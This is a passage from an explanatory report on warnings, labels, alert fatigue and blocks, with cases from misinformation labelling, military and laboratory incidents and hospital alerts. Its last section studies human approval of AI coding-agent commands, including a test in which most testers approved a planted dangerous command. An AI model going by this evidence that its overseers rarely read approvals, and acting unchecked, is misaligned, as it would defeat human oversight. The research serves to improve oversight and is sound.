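| False, labelled | | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unlabelled | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unlabelled | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, labelled | | | 46.0% |

When only false headlines carried labels, a label cut sharing of a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, and the lack of one raised it by 6.4 points. If *p* is the share of false headlines with a label, the two effects cancel when

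13.7 × *p* = 6.4 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.32.

If fact-checkers labelled fewer than about a third of false headlines, the warnings would increase the overall sharing of false news. Pennycook and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but add that the effect may be weaker where people believe most headlines go unchecked.

Adding TRUE labels slightly reversed the effect. It also changed what people thought a missing label meant. When only FALSE labels were used, 38.3% of people said afterwards that unlabelled headlines had passed a check, compared with 16.0% when both labels were used.

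These experiments measured opinions and hypothetical sharing, not how trusted users handle restricted files. In the second one, the researchers told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines and that those found to be true would stay unlabelled, which encouraged participants to treat a missing label as a sign that a headline was true. Staff have more reason to assume that an unlabelled file is unrestricted if their employer promises to label every restricted file than if labelling is patchy.

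### How many accidents could the missed documents cause?

The invented office shows how large the effect would have to be to cancel the benefit of labelling. Suppose that without labels, staff wrongly send 2% of the 50 restricted documents, which is one accident. Labels cut the rate to 0.6% for the 40 documents that carry them, or 0.24 expected accidents. Labelling would do no good overall if the 10 missed documents produced the other 0.76, which requires an error rate of

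(1 − 0.24) / 10 = 0.076,

or 7.6%. Staff would have to become nearly four times as careless with those documents as they were before. Sharing of unlabelled false headlines rose by only about a fifth in the second experiment. A similar rise here would take the error rate from 2% to 2.4%, and the expected total would be 0.48 accidents, about half the number without labels.

The result depends heavily on how many restricted documents get a label:

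| Restricted documents labelled | Error rate on the rest that would cancel the benefit | Expected accidents if that rate rises by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 7.6% | 0.48 |
| 25 of 50 | 3.4% | 0.75 |
| 10 of 50 | 2.35% | 1.02 |

The middle row may be the most realistic for some organisations, since auditors found no header on nearly half of the Pentagon CUI documents they sampled. In that row, labelling still prevents about a quarter of the accidents.

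However, the calculation counts every accident as equally harmful. If labels tend to be missing from the most damaging files, perhaps because the people who wrote them don't know what is in them, labelling could reduce the number of accidents but increase total harm.

### Marking everything

A US defence security checklist, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Marking Classified* (2026), deals with missing labels much as the TRUE stamps did. It requires staff who work around classified equipment to mark unclassified items as well as classified ones. The stated reason is that this "eliminates the assumption that anything not marked is unclassified". If everyone follows the rule, an unmarked printer or document is one that nobody has assessed, so whoever finds it knows to ask.

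The rule covers servers, printers and routers as well as paper. It exempts monitors that display an on-screen classification banner, because many workstations switch one monitor between a classified and an unclassified network. A fixed sticker would be wrong whenever the monitor showed the other network.

Marking every item, including unrestricted ones, takes more work, and people may pay less attention to marks they see everywhere. Someone must also correctly decide which items are unrestricted. A careful reader who might have doubted a blank folder has a reason to stop checking if it is wrongly marked UNCLASSIFIED.

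### The missiles without a sign

In August 2007, the US Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. B-52 bombers carried the missiles in racks of six, called pylons, and staff at Minot were supposed to remove the nuclear warheads first. On 30 August, a bomber took off with one inert pylon and one that still had its six warheads.

Missiles with and without warheads look the same from outside, so staff had to visibly mark the inert ones. Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, the Air Force's official inquiry, found that the inert pylon had two "TAC FERRY" signs, short for tactical ferry, and the live one had none. With documents, the mark usually goes on the restricted item instead. The missing sign should therefore have stopped the handling team, but nobody acted on it, which Raaberg called "simply baffling". One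 possible explanation is that a missing sign does not attract attention.

The team relied on a schedule instead. The squadron had decided to prepare a different pylon for the flight, but its planning slides still listed the original one. A colleague who knew that the original pylon was not ready phoned a supervisor to warn him. The supervisor checked another schedule and the notes on a whiteboard. Both repeated the error, which seemed to confirm the plan, so he let the move go ahead.

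Several checks could still have revealed the warheads. The handling team should have shone a flashlight into a small window on each missile and read the label inside. Controllers did not consult a database that listed the warheads. The bomber's navigator looked at only one missile, on the pylon without warheads. "The pylon carrying the wrong weapons was never inspected," an Air Force general said, according to DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*. After the bomber landed at Barksdale, staff there followed the procedure and found the warheads.

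There is no evidence that anyone meant to move live weapons, but people probably skipped some of the checks deliberately. The driver who towed the inert pylon admitted skipping a required check because he was sure, correctly, that his load was harmless.

The marking had also become less conspicuous. Crews had once put placards on several sides of an inert pylon and orange cones around it, according to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008). By 2007, the board found, crews at Minot used a single sheet of paper, although Raaberg describes two. The board found no written rule specifying what the marking should look like.

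After the flight, the Air Force expanded its instructions to correct the failures and ordered inspections of every nuclear-capable unit, according to an official's briefing published by Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Defense Science Board recommended storing nuclear weapons separately from inert missiles and returning to the earlier practice of having crews verify serial numbers and sign a document at every change of custody. Checking a serial number makes someone compare the object with a record, much as re-entering a patient's initials does in a hospital.

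### The anthrax certified as dead

At Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, staff relied on a label that was wrong. A laboratory there used radiation to kill anthrax spores for other laboratories, which needed them to develop defences against biological weapons. Between 2004 and 2015 it prepared 86 batches, tested each for live spores and issued it a "death certificate", according to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015).

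In May 2015, a private company found live anthrax spores in a shipment. Dugway then retested the 33 batches it still had, using a new method, and found low concentrations of live spores in 17. Samples from those 17 batches had reached 194 laboratories in places including all 50 states and nine foreign countries. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, counted 575 shipments of live anthrax.

The recipients had no obvious reason to doubt the certificates. US rules require any laboratory with even one live anthrax spore to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but exempt those with only dead spores, so the certificates affected which laboratories could legally receive the material. Some laboratories also passed samples on. *DOD shocked by failures in anthrax handling* (Stobbe, 2015) reports that the batches initially went to 86 laboratories, but that the CDC had by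 then traced samples to 183. Reading the label more carefully would not have helped, because anyone who believed it would have treated the spores as dead.

The certificates also promised more certainty than the tests could provide. Testing uses up the material, so a laboratory can test only part of a batch if it wants to ship the rest. For example, suppose that a batch contains 10 live spores scattered at random and that staff test 5% of it. The chance that the test misses all 10 is

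0.95^10 = 0.60,

or 60%, even if the test detects every live spore in the sample. A certificate stating what share of the batch staff had tested would have been more accurate than one declaring the batch dead.

Some certificates may have been correct when staff issued them. The Army could not tell whether the original tests had missed live spores or whether damaged spores had later repaired themselves. If the spores did recover, the labels became wrong in storage, and only a later test could have revealed the error.

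Investigators differed on how much staff were to blame. A Pentagon review in July 2015 found that staff appeared to have followed their procedures correctly but that the procedures were deficient, according to Inside Defense. The Army's investigation in December found that some staff had manipulated or carelessly prepared certificates and other records, but concluded that no single person or failure was directly responsible. Recipients who relied on a manipulated certificate made an innocent mistake, even though the manipulation was deliberate.

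The Pentagon suspended shipments of inactivated anthrax, and the Secretary of the Army extended the ban to other dangerous organisms and toxins. The CDC also suspended the laboratory's permission to work with them. The Army's investigators recommended a validated test for live spores and research into how spores survive radiation. They also wanted the rules to acknowledge that nobody can verify with complete certainty that a batch is dead.

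### The spreadsheet with hidden records

In February 2022, a UK Ministry of Defence staff member emailed a spreadsheet to a trusted contact outside government. He believed it covered about 150 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain because of their work with British forces. It also held personal details from more than 18,500 other applications, according to Professional Security's *MPs on Afghan data breach*, which quotes a parliamentary inquiry.

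He relied on what he could see. The extra records were in hidden rows, according to Arab News' *‘Chaotic’ UK Ministry of Defense criticized over Afghan data leak*, although other accounts mention a hidden tab. The ministry did not learn of the leak until August 2023, when part of the file was circulating online (ICO, 2025). The people listed in the file risked reprisals from the Taliban.

A confidentiality marking would probably not have prevented this leak, because the 150 visible records were already sensitive and the sender trusted the recipient with them. A general warning did not prevent it either. The BBC's *MoD staff warned not to share hidden data before Afghan leak* reports that staff had been advised before the leak not to share information containing hidden tabs. To follow that advice, they had to remember to check for tabs they could not see on the screen.

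A prompt giving the total number of records would have been more useful, because a sender who believed the file held 150 would have seen that it held 18,500. Microsoft's example rule for outside sharing, which blocks files with more than five items of personal data, would have stopped this email, but it would also have stopped the intended file of 150 records. If an administrator had made an exception for the trusted contact, the larger file could have gone through as well. Software that removed hidden data before sending would have avoided the problem without relying on the sender's attention. The inquiry found it "relatively straightforward" to make sure that an Excel file contains no hidden data.

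The House of Commons Defence Committee's inquiry blamed the ministry more than the sender. Its press release, *Afghan allies left in danger by years of delay*, calls the leak "a foreseeable systemic failure rather than simply an individual mistake". According to IDM's *Afghan Data Breach Report Exposes Systemic Failures*, the ministry had not carried out in time the recommendations from earlier data incidents in 2021. It is now introducing a plan for managing digital records and improving caseworkers' training. Training may help staff remember to look for hidden data, but a caseworker in a hurry can still forget, so an automatic check would be safer.

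## Why do people stop heeding warnings, and when does a block do better?

An automatic check can alert a hurried caseworker to hidden records, but he may stop reading its message after seeing it many times. This habituation can happen even if the message is always right. False alarms have a similar effect, because he learns from them that the message is usually wrong. A new design can draw his attention back to a familiar warning, but the warning still won't be worth reading if it is unreliable.

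### How quickly attention fades

People start paying less attention to a warning almost at once. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with further repetition.

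*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tested whether attention recovers overnight by scanning 15 people on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half the warnings always looked the same, and the rest changed between showings, for example by gaining a symbol or a red background, or by jiggling as they appeared.

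An eye tracker counted how many times participants' eyes came to rest on each warning. The average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, the count fell by about 0.25 with each repetition, so it was about 0.76 lower by the fourth showing. It rose by about 0.37 overnight, recovering roughly half of that drop. The brain scans also showed some recovery on most days, but by the fifth day it was not statistically significant. Attention to the changing warnings fell more slowly, although it recovered no better overnight.

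*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, by Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, apparently describes the same 15 people and argues that habituation is an automatic response of the brain, not wilful carelessness. If so, telling the payroll clerk to pay more attention to a flag she sees every day will probably achieve little. But 15 young adults looking at 160 warnings a day inside a scanner are in a very different situation from office workers, and eye movements don't show whether anyone takes the safer course.

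Vance and colleagues therefore ran a field experiment with 102 students, who believed they were helping to rank phone apps. Every weekday for three weeks, each student picked three apps from an online store to install on their own phone. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app required. The researchers had told students to reject any app with permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on this rule before they started, so ignorance of it can't explain their later failures to follow it.

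Students saw fewer than five of these warnings a day on average. Those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start but only 55% after three weeks. For the other students, the store kept switching the warning's appearance among 16 designs, and their rejection rate fell from 87% to 76%.

Habituation may not explain the whole decline. The apps were safe, so a student who ignored a warning came to no harm and may have decided that the warnings were exaggerated. But both groups had that experience, and only the appearance of the warnings differed. Changing the appearance prevented 21 of the 32 percentage points of decline, which suggests that familiarity accounted for about two-thirds of it. Another 32 students, who may have been the most tired of the task, dropped out early and are not in these figures.

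An organisation could vary the look of its own prompts in the same way, but employees who expect every warning to look different may find it harder to recognise a fake one.

### When most flags are wrong

Suppose that one email in 1,000 goes to the wrong person. A detector flags 90% of these misdirected emails, but also 2% of the correct ones. Out of 100,000 emails, 100 are misdirected and 99,900 are correct, so the detector produces

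0.90 × 100 = 90 correct flags and

0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998 false alarms.

The share of flags that are right is

90 / (90 + 1,998) = 0.043,

or about 4%. The detector classifies 98% of all emails correctly, yet 22 of every 23 flags are wrong, because correct emails are so much more common than misdirected ones.

More generally, if *p* is the share of emails that are misdirected, *s* the share of those that the detector flags and *f* the share of correct emails that it flags by mistake, then the share of flags that are right is

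*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| Detector catches every misdirected email | 100 | 1,998 | 5% |
| False-alarm rate falls from 2% to 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
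| One email in 100 is misdirected | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |

Cutting false alarms makes the flags much more believable, while catching more errors barely helps. The last row suggests that another approach is to check only the kinds of email that go wrong most often. These might include first messages to a new address, since both of Carvalho and Cohen's real leaks were such messages.

With the original detector, a clerk who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 96% of the time. Her habit would be reasonable given the flags she has seen, and a more striking design would only make her spend longer on flags that are nearly always wrong.

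### Why an override is not always an error

Hospitals have the best records of how trained staff respond to frequent alerts. In two Saudi hospitals, about 5.1 million drug orders produced 4.4 million alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Inpatient orders averaged more than three alerts each. Staff overrode 95% of all alerts and recorded no reason for 37.7%.

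Override rates elsewhere are generally high. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of drug alerts.

Many of these overrides were good decisions. A doctor may override an allergy alert because her patient has already taken the drug without a reaction, or a drug interaction alert because she plans to monitor the patient closely. In most of the studies that judged overrides, pharmacists or doctors compared them with published guidance. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across studies.

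The override rate alone is therefore no better a guide in hospitals than in offices. Poly and colleagues include a study by Nanji and colleagues, which covered several types of alert in outpatient care. The last column of the table below is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers did not consider appropriate. This calculation assumes that the overrides they checked were typical.

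| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 53% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts about equally often. Most of the allergy alerts were probably false alarms, so the hospital should show fewer of them. The kidney alerts were usually right. Clinicians may have overridden them out of a habit learned from less reliable alerts that looked similar, though the figures can't confirm this.

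The share of overrides judged appropriate also varied widely across the studies, from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other, but the criteria, alerts and patients differed between studies.

Removing trivial alerts does not end overriding either. The primary care practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had already screened out most unimportant drug interaction alerts, but clinicians still overrode 60% of the 24,849 alerts they received. Reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came only from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so it may not represent other clinicians.

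An office would likewise need separate figures for each type of email prompt. Senders might override a prompt about outside addresses mostly for good reasons and a prompt about hidden data mostly for bad ones, and an average across both would hide that difference.

### Making people read the warning

Some designs make people look at the important part of a warning before they can go ahead. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested several of these designs on people hired online to review games. One game appeared to need extra software, and participants could choose in a dialog box whether to install it. Some participants saw the publisher listed as Microsoft, while others saw "Miicr0s0ft", a sign that the software might be harmful.

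| Design of the box | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 61% | 63% |
| Extra pop-up asking people to look at the publisher | 55% | 68% |
| Publisher in high-contrast colours | 39% | 65% |
| Moving highlight, then a delay before "Install" worked | 31% | 60% |
| Retyping the publisher's name | 32% | 60% |

The delay and the retyping roughly halved the risky installations but hardly affected the legitimate ones. These designs helped people tell legitimate requests from risky ones, whereas Google's redesigned browser warning steered all users towards the same button.

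Reading the name did not always stop people from installing the software. Of the 96 people who had to retype the name "Miicr0s0ft" to install it, 31 did so, and 23 of those 31 could pick out the false name afterwards. In earlier trials, people who installed the software despite spotting the error often said that their antivirus program would protect them. Forcing people to pay attention can prevent a slip, but it has less effect on someone who sees the problem and thinks it doesn't matter.

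A longer delay was not better. In a second, smaller experiment, participants decided whether to give a game access to their computer. Increasing the delay from five to ten seconds reduced reasonable approvals about as much as dangerous ones.

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues then tested whether the designs still worked after repetition. They asked 872 people to dismiss the same box as many times as they could in five minutes. One line in the box showed how many boxes they had dismissed. Halfway through, for most of them, that line was replaced by an instruction to press "No" to finish early. Only 14% of people with the plain box pressed "No" the first time the instruction appeared. The figure was about the same, 15%, for the high-contrast colours, which had worked well when they were new. Among people who had to retype the line, 74% pressed "No" the first time.

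The task was artificial, and people who disliked all the typing may have been keener to try "No". But *Harder to Ignore?*, a 2014 follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, supports the result. It compared people who had seen the box many times with people who had seen it less often. With the plain box, more repetition cut the share who noticed the change to about a third. Repetition did not reduce that share with the two designs that made people interact with the changing text.

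These designs take time. Retyping was the slowest design in the installation experiment. Another design made people sweep the mouse pointer across the text, which took 37 seconds at first and under five seconds once they had learned how, but still added three or four seconds to each box.

Forcing people to pay attention helps only if it directs them to the detail that is wrong. A clerk who has picked Martin instead of Martina could copy "Martin" from the screen without noticing the missing letter. Asking her to type the recipient's department would make the mistake more obvious, because she would have to type "sales" when she meant to write to someone in finance.

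### A trial of a near-hard stop

A hard stop doesn't depend on anyone's attention. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how researchers at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals tested something close to a hard stop. They wanted to keep clinicians from combining warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, with an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients taking warfarin.

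The trial began in August 2006 and randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to two groups. In one group, when a clinician ordered the second drug, the computer blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a certain kind of pneumonia. In the other group, pharmacists phoned clinicians about the risk, as they had done before the trial.

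The researchers counted a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the first group and in 13.5% of the 148 cases in the comparison group that would have triggered the alert. Clinicians therefore reordered the drug in 43% of cases with the alert, about half the 86.5% without it. Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians were 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure is the adjusted reduction in the odds, which overstates the change in the proportion when an outcome is this common.

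The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the groups still differed at the end. Clinicians may have become used to this particular alert, but that is not an obvious explanation, since the 55 who triggered it averaged fewer than four alerts each. They may also have learned how to get past it.

The hospital's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients had not received treatment they needed. One waited a day for warfarin, another waited three days for it, and a third waited three days for the antibiotic. The fourth, who was critically ill, did not get the antibiotic, which was meant to protect against infection. Penn Medicine said none of the four came to harm. The board had been so sure the alert would work that it originally questioned whether denying the alert to the comparison group was ethical.

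The alerts in that group involved only 52 patients, so the four whose treatment was delayed or missed were about one in 13. Nobody established whether the alert prevented enough bleeding to justify these delays and missed treatments. That would have required reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs.

A mistaken block stops something that should have happened, while a mistaken prompt only delays it by a few seconds. A clinician who trusts the computer may not challenge the block.

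### Workarounds

A workaround is a way of getting a task done that avoids a control. In Philadelphia, clinicians had two official ways past the block, the phone call and the pneumonia option, and they used the pneumonia option for only seven alerts. When a control has no official way past it, people tend to find their own, as the clinicians who borrowed colleagues' logins did.

An employee whose email program blocks a legitimate file can easily send it from a personal account, paste the text into a chat or photograph the screen. If he does, the block has led him to knowingly break a rule over a legitimate transfer, and the organisation loses its record of where the file went.

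Workarounds can cancel much of a block's benefit. If the detector in the earlier example blocked every email it flagged, it would stop 90 misdirected emails and 1,998 correct ones. If only 5% of the people with a blocked correct email sent it from a personal account instead, about 100 emails would go out unmonitored. Most would reach the right person, but less securely, and nobody would notice any later mistakes people made when sending email this way.

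A block therefore needs an official exception process that is quicker than a workaround. Requesting an exception should still take some effort, because people can pick "business need" from a menu as automatically as they click "OK".

### Choosing between a notice and a block

The email example also allows a rough comparison of prompts and blocks. Suppose retyping a recipient's details takes 6.6 seconds and prevents 40% of errors, as re-entering a patient's details did in the hospital trial. Senders may not behave like clinicians, so the figures are only illustrative.

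| Response | Errors prevented, out of 100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retyping for all 100,000 emails | 40 | 183 hours of staff time |
| Retyping for the 2,088 flagged emails | 36 | 3.8 hours of staff time |
| Blocking the 2,088 flagged emails | 90 | 1,998 correct emails held up |

The detector saves staff time even though 96% of its flags are wrong. Preventing one error takes about six minutes of staff time when only flagged emails trigger the prompt, compared with more than four and a half hours when everyone retypes the details for every email. Fewer prompts should also slow habituation.

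The block prevents 54 more errors than the prompt on flagged emails but holds up 1,998 correct emails, or 37 for each extra error prevented. Leaving aside the time spent on prompts, the block is the better choice only if a misdirected email does more than 37 times as much harm as a delayed one. That might well be true of a file of salaries sent to a stranger, but not of a lunch invitation. If the detector's false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%, the block would hold up only about 100 correct emails, or about two for each extra error prevented.

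No study described here compared every kind of response, so the next table is a judgement based on their results and the arithmetic above.

| Response | Cost of an error | How often staff should meet it | Accuracy the detector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Low, or the error is easy to undo | Seldom enough that people still see it | Low |
| Prompt | Moderate or high, and the user can recognise the error | Occasionally | Moderate |
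| Delay after "Send" | Moderate or high, and the error is hard to undo | As often as necessary | None, if it applies to every outside email |
| Second person | Very high | Rarely | Moderate |
| Block | Very high, or nobody may ever take the action | Rarely for legitimate work | Very high |

A delay after the user clicks "Send" takes no attention, unlike a forced wait before the click. Some senders would probably notice their mistakes in time, as clinicians did with thousands of wrong-patient orders. The delay would not help the new employee who emails the contractor, because he would not reconsider.

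A second person helps if they know something the sender doesn't. A payroll manager can see that Martin works in sales, whereas a busy colleague might approve whatever is on the screen. At Minot, the supervisor who checked a warning about the missiles relied on a schedule with the same error as the original plan. Reviewers who approve requests all day, whether for emails or an AI system's actions, can also become habituated. If 96% of the requests are harmless, a reviewer has as much reason as the sender to stop reading them.

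Clinicians in the Philadelphia comparison group nearly always reordered the drug, but the trial counted only what they did within 10 minutes, and some of the pharmacists' calls may have come later. The result may therefore not be evidence against having a second person step in.

Before it blocks anything, an organisation can estimate its own figures by running the detector silently for a month, recording which emails it would have stopped and asking a sample of the senders whether each email was correct. After introducing the block, it would need to keep checking how long legitimate emails wait for release. The Philadelphia researchers reviewed the side effects of their alert every month and might otherwise have missed the four treatment delays.

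## Do people heed warnings about AI answers and actions?

Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it first shows a permission prompt, which the user approves or refuses. A long task can produce dozens of these prompts, far more than a clerk would see from an email program.

### Approving an AI system's commands

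Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct test of whether people read such prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

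Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline looks like habituation, and it is much faster than in the three-week phone-app experiment. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not report how it chose when to show the command or how many testers had already seen 50 prompts. If people who click quickly got through more prompts, they would make up more of the late group, which would explain part of the decline. Habituation during the session also can't explain why five in six testers approved the command even when it came early. Some may have already formed the habit in their ordinary work.

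The permission prompt gave them little help because it looked like all the others and did not mark this command as risky. In that respect it was closer to the EXTERNAL tag on a hospital's email than to a phishing warning. A flag that appeared only on suspicious commands might have worked much better, but the study did not include one.

Anthropic also had a reason to show that the prompts work badly, since it published the result to explain why it was replacing them with an automatic check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Developers protecting their own files might refuse more often, as people logging in to a bank with their own passwords did. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

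The outcome was also a dangerous command, not a disclosure of restricted information. People need technical knowledge to spot such a command, but they only need to know the rule to see that a contractor isn't allowed to have a file. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would stop an AI system from sending a restricted file. It is better evidence that a person's approval can provide very little protection when they are asked the same question all day.

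In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but this proves little by itself because most of the commands are presumably safe. Anthropic's figures on settings are more informative. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off.

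### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code can also ask users to approve a plan. They reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

Users might review a plan more carefully than a permission prompt because a plan describes the task in terms they can compare with what they wanted, while a single command can be hard to judge without knowing its purpose. Plans probably also appear less often than permission prompts. And a user who rejects a plan before work begins loses less than one who interrupts a task halfway through.

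However, the two rejection rates don't measure how carefully people read. A plan can be safe and still not be what the user had in mind, so more plans than commands deserve rejection. If 40% of plans needed changes and 1% of commands were unsafe, users who read everything and never made a mistake would reject plans and commands at those rates, which are not far from the real figures. To compare attention fairly, researchers would have to insert a harmful step into some of the plans and count how many people noticed it, and Anthropic reports no such test.

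If people do pay more attention to plans, an AI system could ask the user about a whole task at once. A payroll clerk using an AI assistant to send 50 payslips might check one list of names and addresses more carefully than 50 separate prompts. She could still miss one wrong address, especially if she expected the rest to be right.

### Disclaimers and stated uncertainty

A wrong answer from an AI system does harm only when somebody relies on it. The major AI services therefore display notices that their systems can make mistakes (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*). These notices cover accuracy, not restrictions on use. The clerk might not be allowed to pass on an AI summary of the payroll file even if every detail in it is correct.

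Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, tested a disclaimer on 400 people recruited online. The participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in two jars. They answered each question first on their own, then saw advice from the AI model GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was sometimes good and sometimes bad. Participants earned a bonus for correct answers.

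One group saw the plain advice. A second saw it with a disclaimer encouraging them to verify it, and a third saw it with highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. A fourth group saw guidance that didn't state the answer.

The three changes reduced reliance on bad advice, but they generally reduced reliance on good advice too. Only the disclaimer made people better at telling when to follow the model, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance. Leaving out the answer helped people stick to their own correct answers in both tasks, but they took significantly longer. Participants' confidence rose more when they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than when they made the right one.

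This result modestly favours disclaimers, but it probably overstates their effect in practice. Each person answered only four questions, so nobody had time to get used to the notice. People who use an AI system every day may have seen its disclaimer hundreds of times.

The loss of reliance on good advice can outweigh the gain. Suppose that an AI system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and that a user who rejects its answer is right half the time on her own. Without a disclaimer, she accepts 90% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. She ends up with

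0.90 × 80 + 0.50 × 10 = 77 correct answers.

Now suppose that a disclaimer lowers her acceptance to 70%, again for right and wrong answers alike. She then has

0.70 × 80 + 0.50 × 30 = 71.

She accepts 14 wrong answers instead of 18, but gets six fewer questions right overall. A warning that reduces trust in right and wrong answers equally improves accuracy only if the user is more accurate than the AI system, which becomes less likely as the systems improve. Such a warning might still be worthwhile where following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. A better warning would make her doubt mainly the wrong answers.

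Villavicencio and colleagues tested three ways of showing an AI's uncertainty on 192 Americans who had degrees but didn't work in medicine. Each person judged eight hard medical questions after reading an AI answer, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red. Everyone could follow the links in the answer or search the web.

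| Uncertainty shown | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 83% | 66% |
| One score for the answer | 55% | 77% | 62% |
| A score for each step | 52% | 82% | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 57% | 89% | 65% |

Highlighting words increased how often people agreed with the AI system, from 67% of answers to 73%. Agreement rose by about six percentage points for both correct and wrong answers. Since the study contained equal numbers of each, the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. None of the differences in final accuracy was statistically significant.

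The highlighting may have made the unhighlighted words look safe, much as warnings on some false headlines made people more willing to share the unlabelled ones. It was also based on the model's confidence in each word, which can be high even when the sentence is false. Villavicencio and colleagues used the models' uncertainty estimates mostly without adjusting them. These estimates are often overconfident, so better ones might have helped more.

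The scores for each step had a different drawback: people who saw them checked less. They searched the web on about 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who were shown no measure of uncertainty, and followed fewer links. They seem to have treated the scores as checking already done for them. But checking did not guarantee a correct answer. One participant who reported verifying carefully and being very confident got only half of the questions right.

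A disclaimer can even reassure people. In an exploratory survey of 52 people, *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found that some respondents took a notice about possible errors as a sign of honesty. The sample is too small to show how common this reaction is.

### Doctors and cited sources

Most of these participants were judging subjects outside their own work. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 doctors in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions about skin conditions without help, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

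Before giving a final answer, the doctors judged whether each source supported the AI system's answer. The table covers the cases in which only the doctor or only the AI system was right at first.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the AI answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor wrong: doctor adopted the AI answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
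| AI wrong, doctor right: doctor kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The lack of a supporting source worked rather like a warning, though the study did not test one. The trade-off was the same as with the disclaimer. Doctors who found no support resisted nearly every wrong answer, but they also did not adopt two-thirds of the correct answers that would have fixed their mistakes.

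Their suspicion had some basis. When most of the doctors rating a question found a supporting source, the AI system was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. A notice that no source supports an answer would therefore give a doctor more information than a general reminder that AI can be wrong. The danger is a source that seems to support a wrong answer, because it makes the answer look verified.

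These figures rest on only 48 cases in which the AI system was wrong and the doctor was right. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign supporting sources at random. Doctors who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference.

### Invented cases in court filings

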